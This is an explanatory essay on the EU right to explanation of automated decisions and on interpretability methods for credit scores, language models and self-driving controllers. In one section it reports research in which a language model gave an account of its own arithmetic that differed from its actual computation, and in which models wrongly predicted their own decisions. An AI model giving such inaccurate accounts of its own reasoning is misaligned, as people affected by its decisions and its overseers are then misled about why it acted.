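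A different problem with counterfactuals is that there are too many of them. Even the three-input formula allows combinations, such as an income of €35,000 and four years at the address. A network with hundreds of inputs allows far more, and which one a search finds may depend on where it starts. Some are true but useless, because a change too small to mean anything to a person can alter the network's output. The company chooses which to report. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and three colleagues trained models whose counterfactuals seemed to require similar changes from two groups. When they slightly altered the starting data, the favoured group could gain acceptance with much smaller changes, in some cases up to 20 times smaller.

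But unlike an attribution, a counterfactual makes a definite claim about the model, which anyone with access to the model can test by running the altered data. The test works on the largest neural network as well as on a points table. The Dutch authority is right that no technique gives a complete account of an opaque model, but the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case that a counterfactual might be enough. If judges take up that suggestion, some companies with opaque models could meet their duty to explain.

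Whether they should depends on which counterfactuals the applicant gets. If the lender tells her only that she needed €40,000, she can plan for next year, but she has no reason to suspect that a wrongly recorded missed payment led to the refusal. She may find the entry if she asks for her data, but she would not know it was decisive. A fair rule would require the lender to report, for each item she could dispute, whether correcting it would have changed the outcome. That takes one run of the model per item, or somewhat more if combinations of items matter.

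### Language models that explain themselves

An employer might use a large language model to reject job applications, and the model can also write a fluent paragraph on why it rejected someone. The Dutch authority does not accept this as an explanation, because the model cannot inspect its own parameters or training. In an example from the draft, reported by PPC Land, a model is asked for the square root of 9 and answers 3. When asked why, it replies that 3 times 3 is 9. This is a good reason to believe the answer, but it does not explain how the model arrived at it.

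A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

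In arithmetic the false account does no harm, since the answer is right, but it could seriously harm a rejected job applicant. A company can test for such false accounts. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked several language models to alter an input so that their own decision would change, and then gave them the altered input. The models sometimes failed to produce a usable alteration, and when they succeeded, their decision often did not change as they had predicted. An employer that relied on such a prediction might tell an applicant that two more years of experience would have been enough when the model would have rejected her anyway. Newer models may do better, but an employer would need results from this kind of test to know.

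The authority's objection still allows some uses of a language model in an explanation. A company could calculate the lender's three counterfactuals with an ordinary search and have a language model put them into plain Dutch. The facts would then come from the decision system, and an employee could check the letter against them.

### Do explanations help the people who get them?

The Dutch authority's best example of a useful explanation is a Finnish case in which a lender's computer refused a man credit. When he asked why, he learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his mother tongue. The lender was Svea Ekonomi, which the Finnish ombudsman later criticised for rejecting applicants by age. In March 2018, two months before the GDPR began to apply, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that the company had discriminated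 against the man. It prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000.

The man had in effect learned two counterfactuals. They were useless as advice, because he could change neither his sex nor his mother tongue, but they were excellent evidence of discrimination. A company free to choose which counterfactual to give could have told him instead that a higher income would have changed the decision, which might have been equally true.

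The lender also made discovery easy by using sex and language openly as inputs. A neural network that has neither input can still learn from data correlated with sex, such as occupation or shopping habits, to treat men and women differently. No counterfactual would then mention sex, and nobody could detect the pattern without comparing the results of many applicants.

Edwards and Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that a right to explanation is "probably not the remedy you are looking for", partly because algorithms often harm groups, while the right belongs to individuals. Each person must find out that they have the right, ask for the information, understand it and act on it, and few have the time or expertise. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", comparing the right to privacy notices, which most people accept without reading. They saw some promise in explanations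 of the person's own case rather than the whole model. But they expected more from measures that do not depend on the individual, such as impact assessments before a system goes into use, certification, and organisations that can complain on behalf of many people.

A survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026 supports part of this. Nearly two in five of the 1,480 residents surveyed did not know that they could ask for human intervention when a computer makes a decision about them. People who don't know about this right cannot use it, though most respondents apparently did know.

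The case law is more encouraging. Metikoš and Ausloos studied disputes before courts and data protection authorities across the EU, and found that people have used the right to demand explanations, sometimes successfully. The questions that arose were mostly about who is entitled to an explanation, what it must contain, and how to weigh it against interests such as trade secrecy. Metikoš criticizes the Court's ruling but still calls the right "one of the most important remedies" for people who want to contest AI.

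These findings are compatible with what Edwards and Veale feared. The ride-hailing drivers in Amsterdam brought their claims together, and drivers' access requests later supplied the ride data for a collective action over pay. Individual rights were useful there because an organisation could gather many answers and look for patterns in them. Edwards and Veale's objection still largely applies to someone who is refused a phone contract and has no such organisation to help her.

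People who obtain an explanation may still not benefit from it, and the evidence on whether they do comes mainly from experiments. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) showed 127 volunteers the decisions of a simple program that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. Each volunteer saw counterfactual explanations, causal ones ("because you drank this much") or only a description of the case, and then had to predict the program's decisions. Volunteers who had seen counterfactuals did better than those without explanations, but no better than those who had seen causal ones. They were nevertheless more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more.

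*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger series of experiments that gives more cause for concern. Its 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The models all made the same predictions but used either two or eight features, and only some participants could see the weights. Those who saw the weights of a two-feature model were best at predicting what it would do. But participants who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. This matters because the Court of Justice wants explanations to let people find mistakes. The participants were using a model as an aid and had no personal stake in its output, so a refused borrower who knows her own finances may be more alert.

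In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) put participants in a position closer to the borrower's. They gave 267 people a fictional loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. But participants rated how fair the process seemed and did not have to find an error in it.

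The distinction matters because the Dutch authority also defends explanations as a way to maintain trust. Its draft quotes a Leiden researcher who warns that distrust of automated decisions spreads to courts and public administration. But people may trust an explanation that tells them nothing. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 30 people used an app that recommended meals. One group got real explanations, another got sentences that sounded like explanations but conveyed no information, and a third got none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The experiment was small, and a meal recommendation matters less than a loan decision, but a company that measured its explanations by customer satisfaction could easily end up with the sedative that Metikoš describes.

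## Does the right reach self-driving cars and robots?

Engineers who study explainable driving often cite the GDPR as a reason for their work. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey, argues that autonomous vehicles "should not be exempt from the GDPR clause on explanations" because they can collect sensitive information about their users. *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022), which studies how a car could comment on its own driving, says explanations must be intelligible "as obligated by" Article 12.

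Both statements skip a step, because collecting personal data brings a company under the GDPR, but the company owes an explanation only for a solely automated decision. Article 12 governs how a company presents the information that other articles require, and does not require an explanation. If a car confuses its passengers by suddenly changing lanes, its maker does not necessarily owe them an explanation under the GDPR. A legal study, *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024), gives more modest examples of what Articles 13 and 14 require for automated vehicles, such as why a company collects data, how long it keeps the data and who else receives it.

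### Four questions and five cases

The three conditions from *SCHUFA* assume that the company is processing personal data. Nobody doubts this with a credit score, but with a machine it is worth asking first:

1. Does the machine process personal data?
2. Is there a decision concerning that person?
3. Is the decision solely automated?
4. Does it have legal or similarly significant effects on the person?

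A person can demand an explanation only if the answer to all four questions is yes.

| Case | Personal data? | Decision about the person? | Solely automated? | Significant effect? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car brakes too late and hits a pedestrian | Usually | Probably not | Yes, if driverless | Yes | Arguable, probably out |
| A robotaxi service refuses a passenger on a risk score | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless staff review it | Yes, if she loses the service | Clearly in |
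| An insulin pump sets its wearer's dose | Yes | Arguably | Largely | Yes | Arguable |
| A driver-monitoring record raises a premium | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a computer sets the price | Yes | Clearly in |
| A warehouse robot injures a worker | Perhaps | No | Yes | Yes | Clearly out |

### Whose data does a car process?

The European Data Protection Board takes a broad view of the first question. Its *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) treat most of the data a connected car records, even tyre pressure, as personal data if someone can link it to a person, for instance through the vehicle identification number. They add that a car's cameras may record "data subjects that pass by". According to *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing autonomous vehicle data, blurring faces may not make these people anonymous, because their gait and physique,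 combined with the time and place, can reveal a lot about who they are.

The guidelines are less helpful on the hardest cases. They do not cover employers' monitoring of company cars, problems specific to shared transport, or cameras that film public places. They also treat some processing inside the car as a household activity outside the GDPR, such as warning a driver who strays over a white line, provided the data do not go to a company. A manufacturer might claim the same exemption for a private car's braking system, but pedestrians are not part of the driver's household. In *Ryneš* (2014) the Court of Justice held that using a home security camera that also filmed a public footpath was not a purely household activity. A commercial robotaxi operator could not claim the exemption at all.

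The injured person must also find the right data controller. Mulder and Vellinga (2021) explain in *Exploring data protection challenges of automated driving* that this may be the manufacturer, which chooses the software, or the fleet operator, if it determines why and how to process the data. Sometimes both are controllers.

### Refused rides and higher premiums

A robotaxi company's refusal to carry someone resembles a refused loan. A computer scores the person, perhaps on earlier complaints or failed payments, and the company turns her away because of the score. The network that steers the car plays no part in that decision, so she would get an explanation of the score but not of how the car drives.

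The only real doubt is whether the effect is significant. A passenger who has to wait ten minutes for another taxi loses very little. But the effect is significant if the score permanently bars her from the service, or if she uses a wheelchair and no other taxi can take her. If another firm calculates the score and the taxi company draws strongly on it, that firm is responsible for explaining it under *SCHUFA*.

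The Board's connected-vehicle guidelines list usage-based insurance as a case where a company might have to disclose the logic involved. Records from a driver-monitoring system are more sensitive than mileage. Mulder and Vellinga imagine a car with a heart-rate sensor and a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. They classify both readings as health data, regardless of their use. A health insurer that wanted to buy them to adjust the driver's premium would need the driver's explicit consent, separate from the contract for the car. Mulder and Vellinga also point out that EU vehicle safety law forbids giving such data to third parties, although they find its relationship to the GDPR unclear.

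The insurer may therefore have no lawful way to get the record. If it gets the record anyway and a computer raises her premium, she can still demand an explanation, because Article 15 also covers unlawful decisions. The increase changes what she owes under her contract, which is arguably a legal effect even if the amount is small.

The guidelines' advice on privacy could make the explanation harder to produce. They suggest that the telematics company that receives the driving data should calculate the score without knowing the driver's name, while the insurer sees the name and score but not the raw data. Neither company could then explain the score by itself, as with SCHUFA and the lender. Unlike SCHUFA, though, the telematics company works on the insurer's behalf, so the insurer remains the data controller and has to obtain the explanation.

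### The insulin pump

An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose. Of the machines considered here, it is the one that most plausibly makes decisions about a person. Its readings are health data about its wearer, it uses them to estimate her condition, and between meals it usually acts without anyone's approval. One wrong dose may matter little, but several can leave her unconscious. If Mike is right that small automated steps count together when they add up to a serious effect, the answer to the fourth question is yes.

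The second answer is less certain. She and her doctor chose the pump and set its targets, so a court might see it as her own tool for treatment rather than a company's means of deciding about her. If her data never leave the device, the manufacturer could also rely on the Board's reasoning about processing inside a car. Her claim is stronger if the manufacturer collects the readings on its servers and calculates the doses there. The manufacturer would then normally need her explicit consent, because Article 22(4) restricts decisions based on health data.

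### Is a collision a decision?

A lawyer for the pedestrian could make a good case from the text. The camera images of her are personal data, and a network turned them into a braking command that came too late. No human took part, and an injury is far worse than losing a phone contract. The Court reads "decision" broadly, and under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". Article 22(1) also drops the 1995 Directive's limit to processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone. Even if that limit still applied, the GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's movements, which driving software does when it estimates whether she will step off the kerb.

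The company's lawyer would answer that Article 22 is about evaluating people. Buchner (2020), in *Mensch versus Maschine*, describes the article's core aim as protecting individuals from decisions based only on an automated evaluation of their personal characteristics, which would reduce them to objects of a computer program. Recital 71 supports this by referring to a decision "evaluating personal aspects". The car calculated distances and speeds, and would have hit anyone else who stood in the same place. If the network mistook her for a shadow, it did not evaluate a person. On this view, nobody made a decision about her.

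The rest of Article 22 favours the company. The article prohibits solely automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and a stranger crossing the road has neither signed a contract with the operator nor given consent. If the article covered driving, the operator would violate data protection law whenever a driverless car injured someone, unless a statute authorised the driving and provided safeguards. The operator could not know beforehand which of the car's thousands of commands would count as decisions. Human intervention and a chance to contest the result are also of little use after a collision. Vellinga and Mulder (2020), in *Automated Decision-making in Automated Driving*, also point out that the exceptions are concerned with the individual's rights and not with the public interest in road safety.

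The company has the better argument, but some physical actions of a car can still fall under Article 22. Vellinga and Mulder's own example is a car that pulls over when its sensors find that the driver is asleep or drunk. That manoeuvre follows from an evaluation of a particular person, so the answer to the second question is yes. However, a short stop may not affect the driver enough for Article 22 to apply, and the processing may happen entirely inside the car.

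A crash algorithm could come closer still. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus*, discusses software for unavoidable accidents that would estimate each pedestrian's risk of injury or death and steer accordingly. Knowing pedestrians' age and sex would improve these estimates. The paper quotes one comparison in which a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die in a collision as a 20-year-old. Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that human dignity forbids ranking lives by such traits but that software may use them to predict harm. The paper does not discuss Article 22. But a car that steered towards one pedestrian because it rated her as less fragile than another would have evaluated her. She would have a much stronger claim to an explanation than someone whom a car detected too late.

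The warehouse robot is the easiest case to exclude. Many such robots stop for anything that comes too close, whether a worker or a pallet, and may record nothing that identifies the worker. Even if a camera films her, the robot does not assess her. If her employer used the footage to rate her speed and automatically cut her shifts, she could demand an explanation of the rating, but not of the injury.

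### What an injured person can get without Article 22

The right of access under Article 15 applies whether or not there was an automated decision. Anyone can ask a data controller for a copy of their personal data, and ask why it is processed, who receives it and where it came from. The pedestrian could ask for the footage that shows her and for what the software derived from it, such as when it first detected her, whether it labelled her a pedestrian or an unknown object, and where it predicted she would go. If a credit score is personal data, a car's label for a particular person should be too.

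If such records showed that the label changed to "pedestrian" half a second before the impact, she would know that the car had recognised her too late, though not why. In *Rekonstruktion von durch vollautomatisierte Fahrzeuge verursachten Verkehrsunfällen*, Vogel and Althoff think that data from fully automated vehicles could make it much easier to establish how a crash happened.

Her request has limits. She would have to give the time and place so that the company could find her in the footage, which it might already have deleted. The company could blur other people, and it could argue that brake pressure and software versions are data about the car, not her. Some networks turn images directly into steering and braking, and may never produce a label that she could ask for.

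She would not get the reasons for the late braking either, because courts in Austria and the Netherlands have limited the right to information about "the logic involved" to solely automated decisions. The AI Act's right to explanation would not help her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this right depends on Annex III. That list includes the pricing of health insurance but not driving a car, dosing insulin or moving goods around a warehouse. If the Digital Omnibus narrows the right of access, a company might also refuse her the footage because she wants it for a compensation claim.

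### Evidence for a compensation claim

Product liability law offers another way to get the evidence. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation when a defective product causes death, injury or certain damage to property or data, and it counts software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so someone hit by an older car must rely on the previous rules.

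The pedestrian, the worker and the wearer of the pump could claim under the directive if a defect injured them. The refused passenger and the insured driver could not, because they have not suffered the kind of damage it covers. A claim is normally against the manufacturer. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a robotaxi operator that builds its own driving system can be liable even if it never sells a car.

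A claimant first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The footage from an access request may be enough for this. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. For a neural controller, this could include complete logs, test results and reports of similar failures, most of which she could not obtain as her own personal data. The court can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential, and it can require the company to present the evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are reasonable.

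The duty covers evidence the company has. If its engineers do not know why the network braked late, they have no explanation to disclose. But the claimant may be able to win without one. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company withholds evidence it had to disclose, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume it. The same applies to the link between the defect and her injury. The company can rebut these presumptions, which gives it a reason to find out what its network did.

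The directive generally excuses a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer may also try to use this defence by arguing that nobody could have found the fault among the network's millions of numbers, but engineers can discover a fault without being able to explain it. If simulator tests would have shown the car braking late for pedestrians at dusk, the defect was discoverable, even if nobody could have said which numbers caused it.

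## Can a neural controller's action be explained afterwards?

Suppose a court orders the company to hand over everything it has on the pedestrian's accident, including the camera images, the logs and the neural network. Her expert can feed the recorded images to the network and see it brake late again. Working out why it braked late is much harder than reproducing the late braking, and harder than explaining a loan score.

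The lender's formula had three inputs, each of which an applicant could understand and dispute. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes a fairly small network trained to steer a car from images of 80 by 160 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, it has 38,400 inputs, which change about 20 times a second. A single pixel means nothing to a person, so a method such as SHAP, which divides a result among the inputs, has to work with whole regions or objects, and someone has to choose them.

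Each command changes the next camera image, so the expert may have to search several seconds of driving for the cause. She also cannot look up what the network was supposed to do, because a network that learned from human drivers contains no rule about braking for pedestrians. The lender, by contrast, can state the 350-point threshold it set.

### A true explanation that leaves out the failure

Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with an obstacle 40 metres ahead. If it can brake at 6 m/s², it needs

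*v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres*

to stop, so it has 6.7 metres to spare. But the network keeps the speed constant for half a second. The car covers 10 metres in that time, starts braking with 30 metres left, and hits the obstacle at

*√(20² − 2 × 6 × 30) = √40 ≈ 6.3 metres per second*

or about 23 km/h.

If the network issues 20 commands a second, it issued ten commands to carry on and then about 45 to brake as hard as possible. Anyone who asks about the last command before the impact will learn that the car was braking because of an obstacle. This explanation is true and may even be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output, but it leaves out the failure, which lies in the first ten commands. Braking alone could still have prevented the collision after six of them, but not after the seventh.

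The company could therefore truthfully explain nearly every command without ever mentioning the mistake. Choosing which moment to explain gives it the same advantage that a lender gets from choosing the comparison group. The expert needs to ask why the car did not brake earlier, which means comparing what happened with a case in which the network would have braked.

### Heat maps

The most common way to explain a network that works on images is a saliency map, a heat map of how much each pixel contributed to the output. Some methods produce the map by calculating how steeply the output changes with each pixel, and others by altering part of the image and measuring the change in the output.

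Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the image at a time. They studied agents, programs that had learned to play old Atari video games by trial and error. Such an agent is a neural controller in miniature, since it turns a stream of images into joystick movements. The importance of the patch around pixel (*i*, *j*) is

*S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²*

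where *I* is the original image, *I′* is the image with that patch blurred, and π stands for the network's raw outputs. If blurring the ball changes the outputs a lot, the ball lights up on the map.

An agent that won over 95% of its games of Pong, a simple table tennis game, seemed to lure its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. When the agent was lining up this shot, the map highlighted its paddle and little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this one predictable opponent.

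They also tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained some agents to imitate an expert player and hid the expert's next move in a few pixels at the top of the screen. Other agents got random values in those pixels and had to learn from the game. Both kinds played at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The maps clearly showed which agents were reading the hints.

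Thirty-one students then watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Before seeing the maps, 35.5% correctly said that the agent without usable hints had the more robust strategy, and 58.1% did afterwards. About two in five students still chose the wrong agent or could not tell, although the evidence was a row of bright dots at the top of the screen.

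Attention is a different approach because it is part of the network. Kim and Canny's network divides the image into 200 regions and multiplies the information from each one by a weight before it calculates the steering. The weights add up to 1, and a region with a weight of zero cannot affect the steering. A map of the weights therefore appears to show directly which regions mattered.

But a large attention weight does not prove that a region changed the steering. Kim and Canny grouped the highlighted areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time, and ran the network again. In two collections of driving video, 62% and 58% of the blobs had no real effect. Kim and Canny suggest that attention has to cover every place where something relevant might be, such as bushes in a spot where road signs often stand, and that later parts of the network then discard most of that information.

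Their data covered about 16 hours of driving, mostly on motorways by day in clear weather. The network only steered, and they excluded moments when the car was stationary, so the study does not cover late braking. Attention also did not always produce readable maps. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary attention to a driving network called ChauffeurNet produced "vague and verbose" maps.

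### Would an untrained network give the same map?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two simple tests of saliency maps for networks that classify images. The first test replaces the network's trained settings with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely. The second test compares the maps from a properly trained network with those from a network trained on images with shuffled labels, which could only memorise the answers.

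Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. On a photograph of a bird, they produced almost the same map however much of the network the researchers had randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Two other methods had mixed results. In their maps, whether a pixel counted for or against the answer soon became random, but the outline of the bird remained visible, so a person might well have accepted the map as an explanation.

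Some saliency methods mainly trace the edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps these methods produce with the output of an edge detector, which is standard image software that involves no trained network, and the two looked strikingly similar. Pedestrians and cars have clear edges, so a company could show a judge a map that sharply outlines a pedestrian, though the map might have looked the same if the network had never learned to drive.

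Later work has made the tests routine but their results less definite. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the images. Even Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks designed so that the researchers knew which object determined the answer. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the randomisation test to game-playing agents and compared five methods on four games. They point out that some agents' outputs, unlike those of image classifiers, mix estimates of how good the situation is and how good each action is, so a bright patch may concern either. Researchers still apply the test to new image models, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

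Passing shows only that a map depends on what the network has learned. The map could still misrepresent what the network does with the highlighted object.

### Checking the story by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. The claims came from 11 papers in a pool of 90. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

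They then tested three plausible claims using a version of the Atari games in which they could move objects and change the rules of the display. In Breakout, good players knock a narrow tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Maps often light up at the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim there. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when it moves, but it did not do so reliably. The patch faded when the researchers shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right, and mirroring the whole scene did not mirror the map.

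Another claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Its score display was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. The researchers reset the displayed score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent collected fewer points in every case, usually because it died early, so the display did affect its play. Yet the maps hardly changed, and changes in them correlated very weakly with changes in the agent's results (between 0.04 and 0.27).

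Finally, enemies seemed to become brighter on the maps as they approached the player, a pattern Atrey and colleagues had noticed themselves. When they measured it, they found no meaningful relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer made almost no difference.

The original map could still be correct despite the Breakout result, since the tunnel may well have mattered in that place and at that moment. The mistake was to conclude from one bright patch that the agent generally aims at tunnels. An accident investigator could make the same mistake by writing under a correct map of a single image that the car "recognised the pedestrian". Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to find hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by other means.

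Seven years later the basic limitation remains. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) write in *Driving the Wrong Way* that saliency maps show where a driving model finds its information but not what it has learned to represent there. A heat map cannot easily display the weather or the lighting, for instance. In one of the two models they studied, the network's design also tended to brighten the centre of the heat map, where an obstacle straight ahead would appear, and this could hide the real signal.

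### Right for the wrong reason

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains how a network trained to imitate recorded human drivers can match them almost perfectly and still learn the wrong thing.

In one example, a network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera records both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can therefore predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian the driver is braking for. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light does not start braking. A network whose images leave out the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to rely on the pedestrian.

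Tests on further recordings will not reveal the problem, because the light accompanies braking there too. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others, who trained two networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, identical except that one also received the car's past positions. That network predicted the recorded driving better, but when it drove by itself it managed little more than half the distance (145 against 269 on the study's measure) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

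Printing the player's previous move in a corner of the screen produced the same effect in Atari games. In Pong, the network that could see this move was better at predicting an expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing.

Two common forms of causal confusion can occur without a dashboard light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with networks that see several past observations and learn to repeat their previous action. In the related inertia problem, a network that knows the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Both habits are easy to learn from recordings, because at 20 commands a second a human driver's next action is nearly always the same as the last one. A habit of this kind could also explain the half-second delay in the braking example, if the network kept off the brake because the car had not been braking.

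To expose causal confusion, one has to separate the things that always occur together in the recordings. A simulator makes this easy:

| Scene | Network that relies on the pedestrian | Network that relies on the light |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, light on | Brakes | Brakes |
| Pedestrian, light off | Brakes | Does not brake |
| No pedestrian, light on | Does not brake | Brakes |
| No pedestrian, light off | Does not brake | Does not brake |

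Almost all the recorded scenes come from the top and bottom rows, where the two networks behave identically. Scenes from the middle rows distinguish them in two runs.

De Haan and colleagues used this idea to correct the network. They trained one network to work with any selection of its inputs, tried different selections in the simulator, and kept the one that performed best. Because 30 inputs allow over a billion selections, they estimated the value of each input separately instead of trying them all. On two simple control tasks, a few dozen runs were enough to find the true causes. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and rejected the printed number. But it works well only if each input stands for one thing, and they had not yet tried it on realistic driving.

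Researchers have proposed many other remedies since. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies only the situation in which each run starts, without consulting an expert again. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where people look, so that the network learns to rely on the same parts of the image. Training by reward instead of imitation does not necessarily help. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a system learned its reward from human preferences and misidentified what people wanted, even with many comparisons.

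In November 2026, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* still called the problem "a standing hazard" of imitation learning. Each variant of the problem has needed its own remedy, and nobody has shown that a remedy for one variant works for another. The only general solution is to keep asking an expert what to do in the situations the network gets into, which is expensive. Some researchers dispute the diagnosis and argue that the network fails because its own mistakes lead it into situations missing from the recordings. The difference hardly matters to an accident investigator, because a good score on recorded driving is weak evidence in either case.

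### Putting the car back on the road

The pedestrian's expert could use the same technique on the late braking. She would rebuild the scene in a simulator, confirm that the delay occurs there too, and then change one thing at a time. Suppose the delay remains when she changes the obstacle's shape, but disappears in daylight, or at dusk if a car ahead shows its brake lights. She could then report that the network brakes late for obstacles in poor light unless a car ahead brakes first. This counterfactual explanation concerns the ten commands that caused the collision. The company and a court's own expert can both check it by running the network on new scenes.

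She can find out when the braking command comes without a full simulator, by editing the recorded images and replaying them. But to find out whether the car would still have hit the obstacle, she needs a simulation that responds to the car's actions, because braking earlier changes every image that follows.

The method has some pitfalls. Artificial images differ from real ones, and the network may react to the difference. A change may also alter more than she intended. If she moves the obstacle, for example, she also moves its shadow and may cover a lane marking. Many controllers have a memory, so she has to restore its contents as well as the scene. Atrey and colleagues warn that their approach suits such agents less well when an experimenter intervenes repeatedly. Above all, she will only discover the influence of things she thinks to change. If the real cause was a reflection on the wet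 road, she may not find it by varying the light and the obstacle.

### Looking inside the network

In principle, the network itself could reveal what to vary. Each of its layers turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because the same one may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites the list of activations *x* as a sum of features:

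*x ≈ Dz*

The columns of *D* are the features, and *z* gives the strength of each. Training forces most entries in *z* to be zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers look at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "car ahead". The technique became popular in research on language models, and in 2026 researchers applied it to driving.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, examined a small network that proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and picks one. Its inputs are a front camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a route instruction to go straight, left or right. They extracted 384 features, of which 161 fell into four groups: slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns, and right turns. The most active group matched the route instruction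 in 98.3% of scenes.

The network receives the route instruction as an input, so that figure shows only that the features preserve the instruction. It does not show why the car brakes. In a separate test, the researchers combined 9,000 images with different instructions and past motions. The instruction and motion alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the features, and the image played a part in only the remaining third.

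To study braking, the researchers edited only the camera images, turning green lights red and adding stop signs or pedestrians. They noted which features responded, then strengthened those features by hand to see if the car would brake harder. If the features represented the reason for stopping, their responses to the edits should have closely matched the changes in braking when the features were strengthened. The two had the same direction in 61% of cases, where chance would give about 50%, and their correlation was 0.172, so the response to the edit accounts for only about 3% of the variation in braking.

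More than half of the 384 features belong to no named group. Before forming the groups, the researchers discarded 125 features that were active in fewer than one in 200 scenes, because there was too little data to compare them reliably. This cutoff is statistically sensible, but it could exclude the network's response to something rare, such as an unusual obstacle at dusk. The researchers also tested the network only on recordings, so the study does not show how the features would affect a car whose actions change what it sees.

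Motzkus and Bernhard obtained a more useful result from a larger model, which scores each possible path separately for collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, making progress and other criteria. They traced how a group of "car ahead" features influenced these scores. The features strongly affected the collision scores when the path led into the other car, as they should. But one of them also influenced the traffic-light score. In the recordings, a car close in front often indicates a junction, so the model had learned to use the car as a clue about the lights. The researchers found this causal confusion by looking inside the network. If a car driven by this model stopped at a red light, the light might be only part of the reason.

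In the other model studied, removing the rear camera changed none of the features. An explanation that mentioned traffic behind the car would therefore be false, even if the company advertised that the car sees in all directions.

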